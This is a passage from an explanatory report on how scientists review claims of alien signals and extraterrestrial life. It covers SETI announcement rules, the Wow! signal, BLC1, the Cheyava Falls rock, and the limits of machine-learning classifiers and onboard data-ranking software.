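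The third safeguard is to keep the original data until a person has looked at the summary. In the team's design, low-priority data stay on board, and a scientist's request for them takes precedence over everything the software has chosen. People can then correct a wrong ranking, although the data arrive later. But 1,000 of the microscope videos would fill about 1.3 terabytes, and when the storage is full the spacecraft has to delete something or stop recording. Any data still on board when the mission ends are also lost.

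These measures are partly meant to win scientists' trust, since the software comes between them and their own data. Wronkiewicz and colleagues say the software should only help people decide what to collect and send, and should not claim to reach scientific conclusions. Bethany Theiling, who works on such software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, told WTOP, a news outlet in Washington, that her team wants scientists to see why a system reached its conclusion. She also worries that a mission could miss life because of limits on what it can do. Explanations help only with data that reach Earth, so they can't address that worry unless the spacecraft also reports what it left out.

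Perseverance's scientists trust AEGIS enough to use it after most drives, but they give it only spare time and a few laser shots. Mission planners have been more cautious about designing missions that depend on such software. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025), on a proposed Moon rover, says the rover must be able to drive itself with little or no human help. It also lists several ways the rover could analyse its own data and choose what to measure or send, but requires none of them.

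## Claims of alien signals and of life: review rules and test cases

Nobody has confirmed a signal from another civilisation or a trace of life beyond the Earth, so the evidence on how people review such claims consists of written rules and a few well-documented cases. A case can show how long a check took, which test decided the result and where a procedure failed. It can't show the reviewers' recall, the share of real events they accept, because there are no known real events to count. A long run of rejected candidates doesn't prove that the reviewers judge well either, since a team that rejected everything would have the same record.

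### What the rules require before an announcement

The International Academy of Astronautics, a Paris-based society of space specialists, has published rules for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) since 1989. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud* reported at the time that there had already been false alarms, often caused by radar and other human transmissions, and that researchers feared premature claims would embarrass the whole field.

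Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), a discoverer should first verify that an alien civilisation is the most plausible explanation, then tell the other signatories so that they can observe the source from other sites. None of them should announce anything until they know whether the evidence is credible. The discoverer should then inform astronomers everywhere and the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and has the privilege of making the first public announcement.

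The academy's SETI committee shortened the rules in 2010, in a text reproduced in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, and began another revision in 2022. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the consultation. About 15% of committee members commented on a first draft. In August 2025 the group invited more than 350 people to comment on a second draft and received 30 responses, most of them favourable. The committee approved the result in a vote that ended in January 2026, according to the International Astronautical Federation. The final text, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June.

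| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before a claim | Discoverer verifies, then other signatories observe | More than one facility or organisation observes | Ideally, several facilities and more than one organisation, with different instruments and methods |
| Publicity during the checks | None until credibility is settled | No duty to disclose, and no premature disclosure | No duty to disclose, but statements may be needed to dispel rumours |
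| If the candidate fails | Discoverer may publish it as an unknown phenomenon | No specific rule | Prompt, clear correction if the candidate was already public |

The 2026 rules call for better evidence than the 2010 rules, but less firmly. The evidence is better because different instruments and methods protect against errors that two similar telescopes would share. However, under the 2010 rules the checks "will include" observations by a second facility or organisation, whereas under the 2026 rules they should "ideally include" independent observations.

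The rules also set no minimum probability for an announcement, unlike the 1% threshold for asteroid warnings. The investigators have to agree, "to a degree of certainty judged by the discoverers to be credible". This gives the final judgment to the people with the most to gain from a discovery. A peer-reviewed report should set out the data and the checks, but the rules don't state whether the first announcement must wait for peer review, which can take months.

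Nothing enforces these rules. The SETI League (2010), a group of amateur and professional searchers, pointed out that the previous version was not binding, and the new version has no signatories. *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, an article on Space.com, nevertheless describes disclosure soon after verification as guaranteed. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010) quotes Paul Davies, a physicist who worked on the academy's plans for a detection, as warning that the news might leak, or that an astronomer might go straight to the press or a government.

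### A signal that nobody saw until days later

On 15 August 1977, at 11:16 p.m., with nobody present, the Big Ear radio telescope at Ohio State University recorded a strong signal near 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms emit. Ehman (1997), in *The Big Ear Wow! Signal*, explains that a computer measured 50 narrow channels about every 12 seconds and printed one character for each. A digit or letter gave the signal's strength as a multiple of the noise, with A for 10, B for 11 and so on.

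Jerry Ehman reviewed the telescope's printouts in his spare time. A few days after the signal was recorded, he found the sequence 6EQUJ5 in channel 2, which represented a signal that rose to 30 times the noise and faded again in about 72 seconds. A fixed point in the sky would produce that pattern as the Earth's rotation carried it through the telescope's beam. Ehman circled the characters and wrote "Wow!" beside them.

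The telescope received radio waves through two horns aimed at slightly different parts of the sky, so a steady source should have appeared twice, a few minutes apart. This one appeared only once, and the software did not record which horn had picked it up, which left two possible positions. Ehman later discovered that he had also made a mistake in the program, adding a correction instead of subtracting it, and that the printed position was wrong by more than a degree.

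*The Ohio SETI Program* (Méndez, Dixon and Childers, 2026) reports that astronomers have looked for the signal again about a hundred times without finding it. That rules out a steady transmitter but not one that is rarely on. If the observations were independent, a source that was on 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of being missed all hundred times, and a source that was on 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance.

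An instant alert might not have helped much. In 1977 the Big Ear could not follow a source across the sky, so another telescope would have had to turn to the position within minutes, without knowing which of the two possible positions was right. The Big Ear normally observed the same strip of sky for at least three days, so it probably scanned the place again the next night, before Ehman had read the printout. Because of the delay, other observatories lost their chance to catch the signal if it lasted for hours, but none could have caught it if it lasted only three minutes.

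The observatory later solved part of this problem. In the 1990s, when its software detected an unusual narrow signal, it stopped the survey and motors moved the horns along railway tracks to follow the source for about an hour. In the earlier model's terms, the telescope acted first and people reviewed afterwards, which is the better policy when a signal may vanish and a false alarm uses up only an hour of observing.

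The signal's fame also makes it look more exceptional than it was. Between 1977 and 1984, the same receiver recorded more than 40,000 other signals of interest, most of them single pulses of 10 to 30 seconds that never repeated from exactly the same direction. The astronomer Seth Shostak says in Astronomy's *The Wow! Signal* that without Ehman's note, no one would have heard of this one. The most striking of 40,000 signals will look remarkable even if all of them have ordinary causes.

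Méndez and colleagues favour a natural explanation. In 2024 they proposed that a flare from a magnetar, a neutron star with an extremely strong magnetic field, had made a cold cloud of hydrogen brighten briefly. *Arecibo Wow! II* (2025) reanalysed the original data and revised the signal's position, strength and frequency. The group takes the results as further evidence that the signal came from a source in space rather than from interference. But the flare, too, would be an event that astronomers observed only once, and the group still describes the signal's origin as unknown.

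### BLC1, from four million hits to none

In April and May 2019, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia observed Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for 26 hours, mainly to study its flares. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded SETI project, also searched the data for artificial signals.

Breakthrough Listen's software looks for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source produces them. It also allows the frequency to drift, as it would if the transmitter were on a rotating planet. The telescope alternates between the star and other positions, and a signal from the star should disappear when it points elsewhere. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, Price and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software found 4,172,702 narrow signals, or "hits". Only 5,160 of these appeared when the telescope pointed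 at the star and not when it pointed away. People then inspected plots of those 5,160 and rejected all but one, which they named BLC1, for Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2019 | The telescope records the signal for about five hours |
| June 2020 | Shane Smith, an undergraduate intern, starts to go through the data |
| Late October 2020 | Smith finds the signal |
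| 19–30 November 2020 | The team observes the star on three more days |
| December 2020 | The story reaches the press |
| 29 April–3 May 2021 | The team repeats the original observations |
| Late 2021 | The team publishes its verdict |

No person noticed the signal for 18 months, and the review took about another year. Scientific American gives the dates of Smith's search. According to EarthSky, no other observatory received an alert in 2019 because of the delay in noticing the signal.

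Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe the review in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*. They first confirmed that the telescope had worked normally and that no registered transmitter in Australia used the signal's frequency, 982.002 megahertz. They then looked again for traces of the signal in the observations made with the telescope pointed away from the star.

This second check was necessary because the automatic one could have missed BLC1 in the comparison observations even if the signal had been present all along. The telescope had spent 30 minutes at a time on the star but only 5 minutes on each comparison position, and the comparison objects were themselves bright radio sources. Together these differences would make the same signal about three times weaker relative to the noise. BLC1 averaged 18 times the noise, so it would have fallen to about 6 in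 the comparison observations, below the software's threshold of 10. Sheikh and colleagues searched at a lower threshold and found nothing in the first eight comparison observations. The ninth contained a faint signal that did not drift as BLC1 did, so they judged it inconclusive.

They next asked what could have produced the drift. A car or aircraft moving fast enough to cause it would not have stayed in range for five hours. A satellite's frequency would have changed too quickly, and no known space probe matched the drift either. Motions in Proxima Centauri's planetary system could produce a drift of roughly the observed size. The candidate had so far passed every test, including some that most interference fails.

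The team searched archived data from about 7,000 other observations made in 2019 and 2020 and from the rest of the Proxima Centauri campaign. It found five fainter signals near the same frequency on other days. Three of them clearly continued when the telescope pointed away from its target, so they came from the ground.

The team then searched other frequencies recorded at the time of the original detection. It found 111 hits whose drift was proportional to BLC1's, and 36 of them closely resembled it. Another 27 looked like its mirror image, drifting in the opposite direction. The software had already rejected all of these because they appeared in the comparison observations.

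The spacing between the lookalikes revealed how they arose. When two radio signals with frequencies f₁ and f₂ mix in an electronic circuit, they can create new signals at

mf₁ + nf₂,

where m and n are whole numbers, positive or negative. BLC1 and three of the lookalikes were separated by multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, a typical frequency for the small clocks in electronic devices. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that BLC1 was a product of such mixing, and that its strength had happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's movements. Breakthrough Initiatives' *Breakthrough Listen Releases Analysis of Previously Detected Signal* acknowledges that the team never identified the device responsible.

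A coincidence like that is less surprising in a search this large. If one interfering signal in a million varied in step with the telescope, a search with four million hits should find about four of them.

The repeat observations found no signal within 2 kilohertz of the original frequency, but as with the "Wow!" signal, this could not settle the question. The decisive evidence came from data that the software had rejected as interference. Sheikh and colleagues point out that a project that kept only a small excerpt around each interesting signal, to save storage space, would have lost that evidence. The team turned its tests into a ten-step checklist and recommends that two observatories watch a target at the same time, because interference near one telescope is unlikely to appear at the other. Parkes and South Africa's MeerKAT can both see Proxima Centauri for about four and a half hours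 at a stretch.

### Eight signals from a neural network

Researchers have since used machine learning for more of the sorting. In *A deep-learning search for technosignatures from 820 nearby stars*, Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023) applied a neural network to 480 hours of Breakthrough Listen data from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The network reduced the number of candidates by a factor of about 100 compared with earlier analyses of the same data, and it led the team to eight signals of interest that those analyses had missed.

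The team observed the stars again and did not find the signals. Passing interference would explain this, but so would a transmitter that is seldom on, so the eight candidates remain neither confirmed nor explained. Specialists worked on BLC1 for a year before anyone could name a cause. If better software finds eight new candidates in old data, there will be a shortage of people who can do that work.

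### Seven steps towards a claim of life

The academy's rules apply only to intelligent life, so they do not cover a possible microbe in a Martian rock. For such claims, Green, Hoehler and colleagues, most of them at NASA, proposed the seven-step Confidence of Life Detection scale in *Call for a framework for reporting evidence for life beyond Earth* (2021). A claim should become more credible with each step.

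The table applies the scale to Cheyava Falls, the spotted rock that the Perseverance rover found in July 2024. The last column is based on findings published in 2025 and is not an official rating.

| Step | What scientists have to do | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a possible sign of life | Done |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | The minerals are part of the rock, but the organic carbon needs closer study |
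| 3 | Show that life could produce the sign in that environment | Microbes on Earth make similar minerals in mud |
| 4 | Show that known non-biological causes are implausible there | Open, and probably needs a laboratory on Earth |
| 5 | Find an independent second sign of life | Open, and probably needs a laboratory on Earth |
| 6 | Rule out other explanations proposed after the announcement | Not reached |
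| 7 | Make independent observations of behaviour that life should show | Not reached |

Steps 4 and 6 are the weak point, because scientists can exclude only the causes they have thought of. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Confidence of Life Detection: The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. They argue that for most possible signs of life, researchers have explored the non-biological explanations too little to put a reliable number on their confidence.

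As a rough illustration, suppose that one such rock in 100 once held microbes, and that microbes would leave these marks half the time. Suppose also that scientists have excluded every known alternative, but that some unknown chemical process leaves the same marks in 1% of lifeless rocks. The probability that microbes made the marks is then 34%. If the unknown process leaves them in 5% of lifeless rocks, the probability is 9%. Scientists cannot measure how often an unidentified process leaves these marks.

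Vickers and colleagues recommend that astrobiologists describe their uncertainty as the United Nations' climate panel does, by separately judging the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. The scale is also difficult to apply to fossils in practice, because its last step requires observing behaviour, which is impossible with microbes that died billions of years ago. Scientists would instead have to predict what they should find in other rocks of the same kind.

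### Cheyava Falls

Cheyava Falls is a rock about a metre long in an ancient river valley that once fed the lake in Jezero crater. Pale spots a few millimetres wide, with dark rims, cover part of its surface. The Perseverance rover's instruments detected organic carbon in the rock, and iron and phosphate in the rims. The rover drilled a core from it on 21 July 2024. NASA described the find publicly four days later and said it was not proof of life.

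The peer-reviewed paper followed on 10 September 2025. In *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars*, Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues identify the minerals as probably vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulphide. On Earth, these minerals can form when some microbes obtain energy by transferring electrons from organic matter to iron or sulphate.

The same minerals can form without life. Without life, turning sulphate into sulphide normally takes sustained heat, and Hurowitz and colleagues found no sign that the rock had ever been hot. But they could not rule out that organic matter alone drove some of the reactions at low temperature. NASA therefore calls the rock a "potential biosignature", a feature that might be biological but needs more study.

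The rover has no instrument that could settle the matter. Hurowitz and colleagues conclude that scientists need to study the core with more sensitive equipment on Earth. A laboratory could measure the proportions of iron, sulphur and carbon isotopes, which microbes often alter in characteristic ways, and identify the organic molecules individually. It could also slice the rims thinly enough to show the order in which the minerals grew.

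The core is still on Mars. In January 2026 the US Congress passed a budget that did not support NASA's existing programme for bringing Perseverance's samples back. The rock has gone about as far up the scale as a rover can take it, so the next step depends on a spacecraft to bring the core to Earth rather than on further review. Delay does little physical harm, because the core is in a sealed tube and the minerals have lasted for billions of years.

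### A test that is right nine times out of ten

Some researchers hope that software could judge from chemistry alone whether a sample is biological. Cleaves, Hystad and colleagues (2023), in *A robust, agnostic molecular biosignature based on machine learning*, heated samples until their organic molecules broke apart, then separated the fragments and measured their masses. They trained a classifier on the patterns from 134 samples, including living things, fossil fuels, meteorites and chemicals made in a laboratory. The classifier distinguished biological from non-biological samples with about 90% accuracy.

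Wong, Prabhu and colleagues extended the method to 406 samples in *Organic geochemical evidence for life in Archean rocks* (2025). They again separated the two kinds with an accuracy above 90%, and they reported chemical traces of life in rocks 3.3 billion years old. Another group used a related technique on only 18 samples, eight of them from meteorites, and reported an accuracy of about 87% (*Discriminating abiotic and biotic organics in meteorite and terrestrial samples*, 2025). With so few samples, the standard error on that figure is about eight percentage points.

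The chance that a positive result is right depends on the base rate, as it does with Rubin's alerts. If a test is right 90% of the time on both kinds of sample, the purity formula gives these results.

| Share of samples that are biological | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The researchers chose their samples so that a large share were biological. Nobody knows the share on Mars, and it could be zero, in which case every positive result would be false. If one sample in 100 were biological, the test would have to mislabel fewer than 1% of lifeless samples for a positive result to be even 50% likely to be right. A study with fewer than a hundred lifeless samples cannot establish an error rate that low.

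Running the same test again would not help much, since a sample with misleading chemistry would probably give the same wrong result both times. The 90% figure may also not apply on Mars, because all the biological training samples came from Earth and the lifeless ones came from laboratories and meteorites. Martian organic matter has spent billions of years among salts and under radiation, which could have changed it in ways the training samples don't reflect.

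The test is still useful for choosing samples. A positive result multiplies the odds of life by nine, so a mission with room for only a few samples has good reason to favour those that test positive. A positive result could also count as one piece of evidence at step 5, if the other evidence does not depend on the same molecules.

### When to tell the public

The BLC1 team followed the rules but still lost control of when the claim became public. Centauri Dreams' *A Transient at Proxima Centauri?* (2020) recounts that the story reached The Guardian about two months after Smith found the signal, before the team had published any analysis. A team member writes in The Conversation's *A mysterious signal looked like a sign of alien technology* that the secondary tests had only just begun. The public then waited most of a year for the explanation.

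Leaks become likely when many people know about a signal. If each person independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance of at least one leak is 39% for a group of 50 and 87% for a group of 200. A thorough check of a radio signal could easily involve several observatories and a group of that size. The rules call for more independent observers and also allow the discoverers to keep quiet, but adding observers makes it harder to keep the signal secret.

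The best argument for waiting is the very low base rate. Every candidate that researchers have explained so far has turned out to be something other than aliens, so announcing each promising one would produce a series of false alarms. Researchers could also face harassment, and the 2026 rules ask institutions to protect their safety and allow them to decline media work. In a talk, Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist who helped write those rules, argued for taking more time after a detection. *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) presents her talk as a "case for slowing down".

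The argument for openness is strongest when the evidence may vanish, because later review cannot recover the minutes after a signal appears, and other telescopes can help only if someone alerts their operators. Openness also leaves less room for rumours. NASA published the Cheyava Falls find within days, labelled it uncertain, and had nothing to withdraw when the full paper came out 14 months later. That is only one case, and NASA controlled both the rover and the data, so it faced no rival who might announce first or overstate the result.

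It is hard to judge how waiting to announce a possible discovery affects public trust. Supporters of waiting fear that false alarms reduce trust, while supporters of openness fear that secrecy does. A fair test would compare how people react to a confirmed discovery after a history of false alarms and after a history of secrecy, but no discovery has been confirmed.

A team can resolve much of the dispute by treating other observers and the public as separate audiences. When a signal is fleeting, alerting other observatories promptly brings most of the scientific benefit. Most of the harm from a false alarm comes from presenting a candidate to the public as a discovery. In the alert, the team can call the signal a candidate, give its position and frequency, and request observations. The alert will probably leak, so the team should have a plain public statement ready that also uses the word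 "candidate" and lists the remaining checks.

The 2026 rules permit all of this but require little of it. The 1989 rules required discoverers to inform the other signatories promptly, before any public announcement, so that those signatories could observe the source themselves. The later versions ask for collaboration with other investigators but no longer include that duty, although it would matter most for another signal lasting 72 seconds.
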